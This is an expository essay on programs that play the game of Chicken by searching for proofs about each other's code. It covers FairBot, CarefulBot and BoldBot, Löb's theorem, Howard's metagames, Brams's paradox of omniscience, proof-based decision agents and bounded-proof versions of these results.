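Arbital's *Modal combat* works through this match in terms of cooperating and defecting, and derives a formula for CarefulBot's move that amounts to the consistency of PA+1. The entry then mistakenly calls the formula false. PA+1 is consistent if PA is sound, so the formula is true and CarefulBot swerves, as in the table. The entry correctly concludes that FairBot goes straight.

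FairBot and BoldBot crash for a similar reason. BoldBot swerves only if it proves that FairBot goes straight. If it found such a proof, it would swerve. FairBot could then prove that BoldBot swerves and would swerve too, so BoldBot's proof would again be wrong. BoldBot therefore goes straight, and FairBot, unable to prove that BoldBot swerves, also goes straight.

The payoffs for all the pairings are as follows, with the row program's payoff first.

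| | SwerveBot | NerveBot | CarefulBot | BoldBot | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SwerveBot** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **NerveBot** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **CarefulBot** | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| **BoldBot** | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **FairBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Every result holds from rank 2 onward at the latest, so PA+2 proves the whole table. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) likewise note that for any pair of their programs, some PA+n decides how the two play. They also wrote software that computes the moves.

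The table also vindicates part of *Modal Chicken*, which goes on to propose a more elaborate program called AstuteBot. AstuteBot searches several proof systems for an argument that runs roughly "if I go straight, they can prove it, and then they will swerve." It was meant to swerve against itself and NerveBot, and to go straight against SwerveBot and BoldBot, with BoldBot swerving. One commenter couldn't work out what the definition did, and the author conceded that the whole post might be nonsense. But CarefulBot, as the commenters redefined it, achieves all of AstuteBot's intended behavior with a single □.

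### Why two FairBots swerve

Löb's theorem implies that two identical FairBots both swerve, a result that Barasz and colleagues credit to Vladimir Slepnev. They consider it incidental that the programs are identical, and give a second proof that doesn't rely on this. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot swerves and B the statement that the second does. From the two programs' rules, PA proves □A → B and □B → A. A proof of "A and B" would yield a proof of each, so PA proves that if "A and B" is provable, then A and B are both true. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves "A and B".

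This version works for FairBots written in different programming languages, and even for FairBots that search different proof systems. It is enough for the two systems to share a core in which the argument can be carried out. Barasz and colleagues give the example of one FairBot that searches PA+1 and another that searches PA plus the axiom that PA is *inconsistent*. These systems contradict each other, but both programs still swerve.

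CarefulBot against BoldBot has the same circular structure. A proof that BoldBot swerves makes CarefulBot go straight, and a proof that CarefulBot goes straight makes BoldBot swerve. So if "CarefulBot goes straight and BoldBot swerves" is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The two programs reach one of the unequal equilibria of ordinary Chicken, each acting because it found a proof rather than by default.

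In his announcement of the paper by Barasz and colleagues, Patrick LaVictoire explains why two FairBots swerve instead of each going straight because the other does. He attributes the difference to what they search for. Both look for proofs of swerving, and a short proof that one swerves leads to a short proof that the other does. A FairBot goes straight when its search fails. A consistent system can't prove that its own search fails, because that would require proving its own consistency, so there is no similar proof to start a crash.

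People keep arriving at FairBot from other definitions. James Payor's version swerves if it can prove that the other program would swerve *given a proof that this one does*. This sounds more demanding, but the post *Is there only one FairBot?* points out that its formula is equivalent to FairBot's. The post asks whether any program of this general type must be FairBot if it swerves against its own copy and never swerves when the other program doesn't. A commenter, working with an AI model, answered that it must if its rule has no □ inside another □. With nested boxes, it need not be FairBot. For instance, the rule X ↔ □□Y also describes a program that swerves with its copy and never swerves alone, but this program behaves differently from FairBot against PrudentBot, another program from the paper by Barasz and colleagues.

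Researchers have also begun to automate such arguments. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a formalisation in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and a pipeline that writes proofs that pairs of programs cooperate.

### Which pairs are stable

To find the equilibria among the five programs, we look for pairs in which each is a best choice against the other. There are four:

- NerveBot against SwerveBot, with payoffs 3 and 1
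- NerveBot against CarefulBot, with payoffs 3 and 1
- NerveBot against BoldBot, with payoffs 3 and 1
- FairBot against FairBot, with payoffs 2 and 2

All four remain equilibria if the designers can submit any program. NerveBot gets the highest payoff in the game, and no program can get more than 1 against it. A program can get more than 2 against FairBot only by going straight while FairBot swerves, and FairBot never swerves unless the other program does too.

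Two CarefulBots also get 2 each, but either designer could get 3 by switching to NerveBot or FairBot. CarefulBot's weakness is that it swerves whenever its proof search fails. But it goes straight only after proving that the other program swerves, so if PA is sound, it never crashes and gets at least 1 against any opponent. FairBot is instead guaranteed never to be the only program that swerves, and any program with that guarantee must crash into NerveBot.

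Against an opponent drawn at random from the five programs, each equally likely, CarefulBot averages 2, NerveBot 1.8, SwerveBot and FairBot 1.4 each, and BoldBot 1. The equal odds are arbitrary, but the averages show that doing well against the whole group has little to do with equilibrium. CarefulBot has the highest average, yet the only equilibrium that includes it is the one in which it yields to NerveBot.

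The FairBot pair is less secure than it looks, because a designer loses nothing by replacing FairBot with the simpler SwerveBot, which also gets 2 against FairBot. The other designer can then gain by switching to NerveBot. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to address a similar weakness in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where FairBot cooperates even with programs that always cooperate. In Chicken, PrudentBot swerves if PA proves that the other program swerves against it and PA+1 proves that the other program goes straight against NerveBot. The second condition needs the stronger system because FairBot goes straight against NerveBot only when its search fails, and PA can't prove that the search fails.

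The same rank-by-rank calculation shows that PrudentBot swerves with its copy and with FairBot, and goes straight against SwerveBot for a payoff of 3. It gets the same payoffs as FairBot against NerveBot, CarefulBot and BoldBot. A pair of PrudentBots is therefore an equilibrium, and switching to SwerveBot lowers the designer's payoff by 1. But the second condition suits Chicken less well than the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it excludes every program that swerves against NerveBot, which in Chicken is the best response. It can also exclude programs that go straight against NerveBot. The program with the nested rule X ↔ □□Y crashes into NerveBot just as FairBot does, but PA+1 can't prove this, because it would have to prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore goes straight against this program and the two crash, even though each swerves with its own copy.

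No program does best against every opponent, because for any program a designer can write an opponent that punishes it specifically. Barasz and colleagues looked for a weaker sense in which a program might be optimal, but found obstacles to each natural definition.

### Stronger and weaker proof systems

So far CarefulBot, BoldBot and FairBot have searched for proofs in PA. If a program searches for proofs in PA+n instead, the extra axioms exclude all ranks below n. "Provable in PA+n" is true at rank k if the statement holds at every rank from n to k − 1. At rank n and below, there are no ranks to check, so every statement counts as provable.

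Here is how two programs of the same kind play when one searches PA and the other PA+1.

| Rank | CarefulBot with PA | CarefulBot with PA+1 | BoldBot with PA | BoldBot with PA+1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | straight | straight | swerve | swerve |
| 1 | swerve | straight | straight | swerve |
| 2 and above | swerve | straight | straight | swerve |

When two CarefulBots play, the one with the stronger system gets 3 and the other gets 1. When two BoldBots play, the one with the weaker system gets 3. The size of the gap makes no difference, so PA+1 does as well against PA as PA+1000 would.

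A commenter on *Modal Chicken* reached both results without ranks. The argument for CarefulBot assumed that the stronger system has an axiom that everything the weaker one proves is true. It actually has only the axiom that the weaker system is consistent, but that is enough. The stronger CarefulBot swerves only if its search for a proof fails. To prove that this search fails, the weaker system would have to prove that the stronger one is consistent, which it can't do unless it is inconsistent. So the weaker CarefulBot finds no proof and swerves. The stronger system can carry out this argument because it has the weaker one's consistency as an axiom. The stronger CarefulBot therefore proves that its opponent swerves, and goes straight.

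The commenter noticed that swapping "swerve" and "go straight" turns CarefulBot's rule into BoldBot's. By the same argument, the weaker BoldBot goes straight and the stronger one swerves. The commenter wasn't sure of this, but the ranks confirm it.

In both games the stronger program predicts the weaker one's default move and makes the best response to it. If the default is to swerve, the stronger program goes straight and gets 3, but if the default is to go straight, it has to swerve to avoid a crash and gets only 1. The weaker program comes first in logical order because the stronger one responds to its default. BoldBot uses the advantage of moving first by going straight by default, while CarefulBot, like SwerveBot, wastes it by swerving.

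Two designers committed to CarefulBot would therefore each want the stronger proof system, while two committed to BoldBot would each want the weaker one. If the systems turn out equally strong, two CarefulBots both swerve and two BoldBots crash.

Strength matters only in these two matchups. In every other pairing of the five programs, the moves are the same whatever proof systems the programs search. For example, FairBot with PA beats CarefulBot with PA+1000. CarefulBot would go straight only if it proved that FairBot swerves, and FairBot would swerve only if it proved that CarefulBot swerves. Those two proofs can't both be correct, however strong the systems are.

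Further reasoning helps more reliably in games of pure opposition. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* proves that for any finite set of these programs, the other player has a program that beats them all by following their moves up the ranks until they settle. Either player can therefore always find a better program, so the game has no equilibrium, even if the designers choose their programs at random. In Chicken, by contrast, NerveBot gets 3 against a program that predicts it, without predicting anything itself.

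The same post describes how two designers can draw lots without a shared coin. The method was made for a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but its programs don't use the payoffs, so it also works in Chicken. Designer 1 submits BoldBot or CarefulBot with equal chances, both searching PA+1. Designer 2 chooses with equal chances between two programs that depend only on the opponent's move at rank 0. One copies that move and the other does the opposite. BoldBot swerves at rank 0 and CarefulBot goes straight, so designer 2's program responds differently to each. Exactly one side goes straight in each of the four possible games, and each side does so in two of them, so the programs never crash and both designers average 2. But the arrangement isn't an equilibrium in Chicken, because designer 2 could submit NerveBot and get 3 every time.

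### Loops of mutual prediction

When each program's move depends on a prediction of the other's, the predictions form a loop. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* calls such a loop stable if some set of predictions comes true when the programs act on them. Two FairBots are in a stable loop because if each proves that the other swerves, both swerve, and the proofs are correct.

The essay's example of an unstable loop is ContrarianBot, which follows CarefulBot's rule, playing against a copy of itself. If it proved that its copy swerves, both would go straight and the proof would be wrong. No such proof can exist, so both copies swerve by default. "CarefulBot swerves against its copy" is therefore true, but the program's own proof system can't prove it.

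This instability comes from the symmetry between the copies. In Chicken, the rule "do the opposite of the other" has two solutions, each with one program going straight and the other swerving, but identical programs can't reach either. Giving one CarefulBot a stronger proof system breaks the symmetry, and the pair then reaches the solution that favours that program.

A reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs, handles unstable loops differently, by randomising its answer when no definite answer would be consistent. When two identical best-responders play Chicken, the only consistent result is that each goes straight half the time, so they crash in 25% of games, as in the randomising equilibrium of ordinary Chicken. Two CarefulBots do better because both fall back on swerving.

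A self-fulfilling prediction can also lead to a bad outcome. The essay's RaifBot (FairBot with the F and the r swapped) swerves unless it proves that the other program goes straight. It follows the same rule as the program that Critch and colleagues found defecting against its own copy, so two RaifBots crash, although both swerving would have been just as consistent. Two FairBots reach the good outcome because they search for a proof of a different statement, so the essay's author concludes that a designer has to tell a program which self-fulfilling predictions to look for. The author proposes a reasoning module that takes a list of acceptable outcomes, in order of preference, and returns a proof of the best one it can prove.

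In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two designers could easily give their modules compatible lists, with mutual cooperation as the best outcome both can accept. In Chicken, each designer would put first the outcome in which their own program goes straight and the other swerves. Either designer's first choice can be self-fulfilling, and the logic favours neither. Barasz and colleagues left this as an open problem. They wrote that in games with more than one reasonable outcome, programs like FairBot and PrudentBot turn the original game into a coordination or bargaining game, but give no insight into how to resolve it.

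## Why the better predictor can lose

When two BoldBots play, the one with the stronger proof system loses, because it proves that the other will go straight and so it swerves. Game theorists knew about such defeats long before anyone wrote these programs.

### Choosing a response instead of a move

Nigel Howard's theory of metagames, from his *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971), describes players who predict the other player's move before choosing their own. *The Theory of Conflict Analysis* (Ille, 2013) summarises the construction, which replaces one player's list of moves in an ordinary game with a list of responses. Each response specifies a move for every move the other player might make.

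Chicken has two moves, so there are four responses. Suppose player 1 is the one who predicts. Player 1's payoff comes first.

| Player 1's response | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Always go straight | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Do the same | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Do the opposite | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |

If player 1 is a best-responder, it does the opposite of whatever player 2 does, because no other response earns it more. But if player 2 knows that player 1 will do this, player 2 goes straight and gets 3, which leaves player 1 with 1. Player 1 can get 3 in equilibrium only by always going straight, which makes the prediction useless.

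Howard then repeated the step, so that player 2 chooses a response to each of player 1's four responses. At this level both players can swerve in equilibrium. Player 1 picks "do the same", and player 2 swerves against "do the same" but goes straight against the other three. If player 1 switched to "always swerve" or "do the opposite", its payoff would fall from 2 to 1, and switching to "always go straight" would cause a crash. If player 2 went straight against "do the same", player 1 would go straight too, and they would crash.

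Howard proved a theorem that makes it unnecessary to keep adding levels. An outcome is stable for a player at some level if the player has no move that guarantees something better. In Chicken, no move guarantees more than 1, so every outcome is stable at some level except the crash, where swerving guarantees an improvement. Tennenholtz's theorem for programs sets the same threshold.

Howard's theory allows a player to punish at a cost to themselves. Conflict Analysis, a method Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel later built on his work, counts a countermove as a deterrent only if it benefits the player who makes it. Going straight against someone already going straight fails that test. Mutual swerving is stable in their method only because each player fears that the other might switch at the same moment, which would cause a crash. Ille calls this a weaker and rarer form of stability, and considers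 it very restrictive to assume that players know of each other's ability to anticipate.

### Playing against an omniscient opponent

The political scientist Steven Brams came to the same problem in the early 1980s by asking how a person would fare in games against God. *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* considers a superior being who foresees the person's choice. A person who knows the being can do this goes straight, so the being has to swerve and gets 1.

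There are 78 structurally different two-player games in which each player has two moves and strictly ranks the four outcomes. Brams found that Chicken and five others are open to this paradox, where the person gets their best outcome and the omniscient being gets something worse. In two other games, the person gets only their second-best outcome, and both players would prefer a different outcome that the being's omniscience prevents them from reaching.

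Gizmodo's *Why an omniscient foe will always lose a game of chicken* turns this into advice for a space traveller who meets an all-knowing alien: challenge him to a race in shuttles and floor it. (The article allows that this may also get the traveller killed.)

Foresight puts the being at a disadvantage in Chicken only if the person knows about it. Suppose the person doesn't know and goes straight half the time, as in the randomising equilibrium. The being then gets 3 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 2, compared with the 1.5 it would get without foresight.

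Imperfect foresight can also put the predictor at a disadvantage. Suppose the opponent predicts your move correctly with probability p, whichever move you choose, and best-responds to its prediction. Going straight gives you 3p on average, and swerving gives you 1p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p, so going straight is better whenever p is above 1/2. If you go straight against a predictor that is right 90% of the time, you get 2.7 on average and the predictor gets 0.9. SwerveBot would do better than the predictor, which crashes in one game in ten.

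Brams's remedy was to change the rules. In his theory of moves, the players start at some outcome and take turns to switch or stay. Suppose both start by swerving and player 1 considers going straight. Player 2 could answer by going straight too. Player 1 would then swerve to escape the crash, and player 2, now getting 3, would stop there. Player 1 would end up with 1, so player 1 does better to stay at the starting outcome and get 2.

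This reasoning applies to a diplomatic standoff, where both sides can escalate and then back down, but not to drivers, who can't change their moves after a collision, or to programs that return one move each. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues against Brams that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, and that omniscience isn't the only divine property that can be a liability in them.

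Brams (2007) also concludes in *Superior Beings* that in many games a person can't tell from the result whether the opponent was superior, because an ordinary player in the same position would have done no better. Someone who goes straight against an omniscient being in Chicken sees it swerve, just as SwerveBot would.

### A game of claims

Vladimir Slepnev gives a version without gods. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. One player is a human, and the other is an agent that can fully simulate the human and follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which tells an agent to follow the policy that looked best before it learned certain facts. The human knows only that the agent predicts very well, and reasons that it will foresee a 9 and settle for 1. So the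 human writes 9, and the agent writes 1.

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, quotes this game from a 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein, who find it unsatisfactory that more predictive power can harm an agent. The post shrinks the range to 0 to 3 and compares the resulting game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, but commenters pointed out that it is closer to Chicken. If the choice is between 1 and 2, two players who both write 2 get nothing, and the best answer to a 2 is a 1. It isn't quite Chicken, because a player who writes 1 gets 1 whatever the other does. The post also calculates how accurate the predictor must be for the bold claim to be worthwhile, and gets the same threshold of 1/2.

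One commenter objected that the human is a perfect predictor too, since the agent does exactly what the human expected. That seems right, but the human predicts how the agent would respond to any number, which requires only a rough idea of how the agent works, while the agent predicts the number itself. In Howard's terms, the agent has already settled on "do the opposite", and the human knows this and picks the best move against it.

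Another commenter said that a rock resting on the accelerator would beat any intelligent opponent at Chicken. Others replied that a rock has no payoffs and so can't win anything. Either way, the other driver has to swerve. For a designer who does have payoffs, submitting a rock is a commitment equivalent to submitting NerveBot.

The post considers what would happen if the two players were formal systems and the weaker one made its own hostile move provable, so that the stronger one had to prove it too. Two BoldBots of unequal strength behave this way.

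### Agents that prove what each move would earn

The omniscient being treats the person's move as a fact and reacts to it. A better agent might work out how the other player's move depends on its own. Slepnev proposed building such an agent as a theorem prover. It reads the code of the whole game, including its own, and searches for proofs of statements like "if I do this, I get that much". It then takes the action with the highest proven payoff.

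In Chicken, going straight can pay only 3 or 0, and swerving can pay only 2 or 1. So the agent can work down this list and act on the first statement that PA proves:

1. If I go straight, I get 3.
2. If I swerve, I get 2.
3. If I swerve, I get 1.
4. If I go straight, I get 0.

If it proves none of them, it swerves.

This design is weak because it relies on "if" statements. In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, whether or not B is true. An agent that proves it won't take some action can therefore prove that the action would yield any given payoff. Logicians who work on these agents call such results spurious proofs.

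A simple agent can take a $5 note instead of a $10 note because of a proof about its own choice. The agent searches for a proof of a pair of statements, "if I take the $5, I get x" and "if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one with x > y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let S be the pair with x = 5 and y = 0. If PA proves S, the agent takes the $5. It then gets $5, so the first statement is true, and it doesn't take the $10, so the second is vacuously true. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □S → S, and by Löb's theorem it proves S. The agent therefore finds a proof and takes the $5.

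The usual fix is the "chicken rule", which is unrelated to the game of Chicken. The name comes from the idea that the agent is "playing chicken with the universe". The agent first looks for a proof that it *won't* take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action. Now suppose PA proved S. Taking the $10 pays $10, not 0, so PA could also prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. The chicken rule would then make the agent take it, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, it can't prove S.

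An agent that starts its search from the highest payoff has something like this rule built in. If the Chicken agent could prove that it swerves, it could also prove "If I go straight, I get 3," because the "if" part would be false. It would then go straight, so the first proof would be wrong. PA therefore can't prove that this agent swerves, even when it does.

### How such an agent plays Chicken

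The rank-by-rank method from the pairing table also works for this agent. With every program searching PA, the results are as follows.

| Opponent | Agent's move | Opponent's move | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwerveBot | straight | swerve | 3, 1 |
| NerveBot | swerve | straight | 1, 3 |
| CarefulBot | swerve | swerve | 2, 2 |
| BoldBot | straight | swerve | 3, 1 |
| FairBot | swerve | straight | 1, 3 |
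| Exact copy | swerve | swerve | 2, 2 |

Against an exact copy, PA proves from the code that both moves are the same. It can therefore prove "If I swerve, I get 2" but not "If I go straight, I get 3". Since the copy would go straight too, the second statement could be true only if the agent never went straight, which PA can't prove. Both agents therefore swerve. The best-responder had no consistent answer to its copy because it reacts to the copy's move, whereas this agent reasons that the copy will make the same move it does.

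The BoldBot result depends on the argument that AstuteBot was meant to find in *Modal Chicken*, in which the opponent swerves because the agent provably goes straight. This argument works for the agent with the list. Suppose PA proves "if I go straight, BoldBot swerves". The agent finds the proof and goes straight. BoldBot can verify that this search succeeds, so it proves that the agent goes straight, and swerves. The statement is then true. PA can prove that the statement's provability implies its truth, so by Löb's theorem PA proves the statement, and the agent gets 3.

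If we add the chicken rule as a separate step before the search, the same argument fails. A PA proof that the agent goes straight would now make the agent swerve, so if PA is sound there is no such proof. BoldBot swerves only when it finds such a proof, so it goes straight, and the agent gets at most 1. The rule blocks spurious proofs by making the agent's moves unprovable in PA, but here the agent needed BoldBot to prove that it would go straight. If BoldBot searches the stronger theory PA+2, it can prove this despite the rule, and it swerves again.

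Now suppose the opponent is another agent of this kind with different code. Each agent would like to prove "if I go straight, the other swerves". Both versions of that statement are true exactly when at least one agent swerves. If PA proved either version, both agents would find a proof, go straight, and crash, so the statement would be false. If PA is sound, it therefore proves neither version. When the agents share the same list and proof system, PA can still prove that their moves match, and both agents swerve and get 2.

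The two agents act differently when one has more axioms. If one agent searches for proofs in PA and the other in PA+1, the ranks show that the weaker agent swerves and the stronger one goes straight. PA+1 proves that at least one of them swerves, and only the stronger agent can act on that proof. The better predictor wins here, as it does between two CarefulBots, because the weaker agent's default is to swerve.

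FairBot is the most awkward opponent in the table. SwerveBot gets 2 against FairBot, but the proof-based agent gets only 1, even though it also swerves. FairBot can't prove that the agent will swerve, because an agent that had that proof would have gone straight. Giving FairBot more axioms doesn't help, because the agent still goes straight at the ranks where FairBot would need it to swerve. The agent scores one point less than SwerveBot because it is ready to exploit a partner whose move it can work out.

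### When the agent simulates its predictor

Newcomb's problem, from decision theory, is a sharper form of this trouble. In Gizmodo's version, an alien offers you two boxes, and you can take both or only the second. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if a predictor foresaw that you would take it alone, and nothing if the predictor foresaw that you would take both. People who take only the second box tend to leave with $1 million, while people who take both tend to leave with $1,000.

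An updateless agent takes one box, because the predictor's decision depends on what kind of agent it faces. Gary Drescher described an exception known as "agent simulates predictor". The predictor is accurate but has less computing power than the agent. It can't run the agent's program to the end, so it predicts the agent's choice by shorter reasoning. The agent can run the predictor's whole program and learn what it put in the box. Once the agent knows the contents, it takes both boxes, because that pays $1,000 more whether the box is full or empty. The predictor has predicted this and left the box empty.

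A weaker agent that couldn't simulate the predictor would have taken one box and got $1 million.

The agent arguably makes an elementary mistake when it treats the predictor's output as settled, because that output depends on the agent's choice. But seeing the mistake at the last moment doesn't help much. If the agent has correctly computed that the box is empty and then takes only that box, it gets nothing. The agent can get the $1 million only if the predictor can derive in advance that it will take just the one box.

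The result also doesn't depend on computing power alone. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a formal model by Slepnev in which either the agent or the predictor has more computing power, and the other has stronger axioms that can prove the first one's proof system is sound. In the two cases the post works through, a proof-based updateless agent takes one box for the right reasons in one case and takes both boxes in the other.

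In Chicken, FairBot is the predictor. Any program that provably swerves against it gets a payoff of 2. The agent can't get this payoff because if it found a proof that FairBot swerves, it would go straight to get 3.

### Repairs

The simplest fix is for the agent to stop its search before it can work out what the predictor does. It can still reason that the predictor can follow a quick decision to take one box. But an agent that always stops early will do badly in situations where longer thought helps, so it needs a way to tell the two kinds of situation apart.

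abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes separating the choice of a policy from the thinking that comes after it. The proposal uses a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. It works like a betting market on those statements, so an agent can consult an earlier or a later state of the market. The agent uses an early state to choose a policy, which specifies what to do in response to anything it computes later. At that point it can already trust that the predictor tends to be right without yet knowing what it predicted. A policy of taking one box then looks best, and the agent keeps to it after it has computed the contents.

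A policy chosen from a very early state may be foolish because the market's probabilities are still chaotic, but by a late state the agent already knows the predictor's output, and the old problem returns. The post leaves open whether there is a principled way to choose a state in between. Richard Ngo suggested in a comment that the agent could first run the inductor to a still earlier state and start from there. That would give it some basis for deciding, but somebody would still have to decide how early that state should be.

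This repair is harder for agents that rely on proofs. To choose well, the agent would have to stop reasoning while the predictor can still prove what the agent will do, but after the agent has established that the predictor's proofs are reliable. There may be no such moment, because Löb's theorem limits what a proof system can establish about its own reliability, and the predictor's system may be stronger than the agent's. A logical inductor avoids this problem by learning to trust a source that keeps being right, without a proof that it always will be.

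Policy selection also changes what the agent does in Chicken. Suppose the agent believes early on that its opponent predicts well and yields to anyone who goes straight. Its best policy is then to go straight whatever it computes later, and it gets 3. A commenter on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* similarly proposed that the agent in Slepnev's game could turn itself into one that always writes 9. But if the human also writes 9, both get nothing. In Chicken, two agents with the same early beliefs about each other will both go straight and crash.

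A predictor can instead refuse to yield to opponents that count on it yielding. In Howard's table, this means choosing "do the same" over "do the opposite". It doesn't have to refuse every time. Suppose it swerves against anyone it expects to swerve, and goes straight with probability r against anyone it expects to go straight. Its opponent then gets 2 by swerving and, on average, 3(1 − r) by going straight, so swerving is better whenever r is above 1/3. This works only if the opponent knows about the policy and believes it. Against NerveBot, which never reacts, a predictor with r above 1/3 crashes in more than a third of games.

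## Programs with limited computation

In the pairing table, CarefulBot, BoldBot and FairBot search every proof in PA, which no computer can do. A real program has to stop searching at some point and move. Suppose it checks only proofs of up to k characters, and let CarefulBot(k) be CarefulBot with this limit. Its search can now fail either because no proof exists or because every proof is too long.

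When the cap k is very small, each program plays its default move. A proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, and that statement must name both programs, so every search fails below a certain k. CarefulBot then always swerves, while BoldBot and DupocBot (FairBot with a cap) always go straight. Two DupocBots with tiny caps crash. BoldBot and NerveBot also crash, although a longer search would have proved that NerveBot goes straight. CarefulBot does better with a small cap because its guarantee against crashing doesn't depend on the length of the search.

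### Löb's theorem with a cap

The argument that two FairBots swerve relied on Löb's theorem, which puts no limit on the length of proofs. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version for proof searches with a length limit. Let C(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose the proof system can show, for all k at once, that if C(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then C(k) is true. Then, for every k above some threshold, C(k) has a proof of at most k characters.

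Let C(k) be the statement that two copies of DupocBot(k) both swerve. If C(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both copies find it and swerve, so C(k) is true. The proof system can verify this implication from the source code with k left as a variable. So for every k above some threshold, both copies find a proof and swerve.

The proof fits under the cap even though it is about searches that run up to the cap. The system proves a single general statement, that C(k) holds for every k above the threshold, and that proof has a fixed length. Applying it to a particular k adds only a few lines that mention k, and writing k in binary takes few digits (a billion takes 30). The length of the whole proof therefore grows about as slowly as the number of digits in k, and the cap soon exceeds it.

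This depends on how the system writes numbers. PA traditionally writes 5 as SSSSS0, where S means "the number after", so writing k alone would take more than k characters. Critch therefore assumes a system with binary numerals. He also measures proof length in characters rather than lines, because a three-line proof could have a first line too long for any physical computer.

The two programs can have different code and different caps. Critch proves that if each program swerves whenever it finds a proof that the other swerves, both will swerve, provided both caps are large enough and each program can search longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer. Once two DupocBots both have large enough caps, a larger cap gives neither an advantage.

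Duclaux and colleagues prove that thresholds for k exist but don't compute them, so a designer can't tell from their results whether a billion characters is enough. They also remove an assumption in Critch's version of the theorem, that a system can confirm one of its own proofs with a second proof whose length is at most proportional to the first. Instead, they prove a weaker bound for a specific system, in which the length of the second proof may grow as the 16th power of the length of the first. This bound is enough because the argument confirms only proofs that are very short compared with k. Proving it takes up 96,000 of the 159,000 lines of their Lean formalisation. Language models wrote most of the code, and Lean checked every proof.

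Löb's theorem also implies that one program makes the same move against every opponent, even though its rule refers to the opponent's move. Critch and colleagues described a program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, the other defects", and expected it to cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues showed that with a large enough cap it defects against everyone. In Chicken, the program would go straight if it proved "if I swerve, the other goes straight". A proof that the program goes straight would also prove this statement, because the "if" part would be false, and the program would then go straight. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, much as one did for the agent that took $5 instead of $10, so the program plays exactly like NerveBot.

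### Identical programs and swapped programs

The cap does not affect a game between two identical CarefulBots or two identical BoldBots. The copies must make the same move, so any proof that made them depart from their default move would be wrong, whatever its length. Two CarefulBots therefore both swerve, and two BoldBots crash, at every k.

Duclaux and colleagues found another way to use symmetry. Their proof system S is PA with two extra symbols, one for each move. Its only additional axiom is that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof therefore gives a valid proof of the swapped statement, with the same length.

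We can also swap the moves throughout a program's code, including in the statements it tries to prove. We call the result the program's twin. Whenever the original finds a proof, the twin finds the swapped proof under the same cap. So if two programs play each other and then their twins do, each twin makes the opposite move from its original.

This determines how a program plays against its twin. Suppose the program makes move a and the twin makes move b. Swapping both programs gives the same match with the seats exchanged, so the twin must make the opposite of a. The twin's move was b, so a and b are opposites.

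The theorem covers programs that never mention payoffs. This excludes the agent that searches for proofs of statements like "if I go straight, I get 3", because swapping the moves would make those statements describe a different game.

Duclaux and colleagues used the theorem to answer a question that Critch and colleagues had left open. CupodBot cooperates unless it proves that the other program defects, which makes it DupocBot's twin, so the two must make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates when the other program defects. Therefore, at every cap, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. In Chicken, DupocBot would get 3 and CupodBot 1.

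Duclaux and colleagues study only the Prisoner's Dilemma, but since these programs ignore payoffs, we can apply the theorem to Chicken. BoldBot's rule is CarefulBot's rule with "swerve" and "go straight" swapped. So two BoldBots make the opposite moves to two CarefulBots with the same caps. For every k, when CarefulBot(k) plays BoldBot(k), exactly one of them goes straight.

Which program goes straight depends on k. When k is so small that both searches fail, CarefulBot swerves and BoldBot goes straight and gets 3. When k is large, the capped version of Löb's theorem applies to the statement "CarefulBot goes straight and BoldBot swerves", because a short enough proof of it would make it true. CarefulBot then gets 3.

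### Proving that a search fails

With unlimited searches, the CarefulBot with the stronger proof system gets 3, even if its only advantage is a single extra axiom. Suppose one CarefulBot has a cap of K and the other has a smaller cap of k. Does the larger cap have the same effect?

The two programs can't crash, since each goes straight only after proving that the other swerves. To get 3, the larger program must find a proof of at most K characters that the smaller one swerves. The smaller program swerves only if its own search fails, so the larger program has to prove that this search fails.

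Such a proof always exists if the search fails. It can go through every text of up to k characters and confirm that none proves the statement. But this proof is enormously long. With an alphabet of 100 characters and k = 1,000, there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts to check.

Duclaux and colleagues show that when a capped proof search fails, there isn't always a proof of that failure that fits within the same cap. Their counterexample is a program that searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that it goes straight against its own copy. It swerves if it finds one and goes straight otherwise. BoldBot(k) does this when it plays its copy.

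Since two identical BoldBots crash, this search fails and the program goes straight. Suppose that whenever a search through proofs of up to k characters fails, there is a proof of at most k characters that the program makes its default move. For this program, that would be a proof that it goes straight, and its search would have found it. But the search failed, so no proof that short exists.

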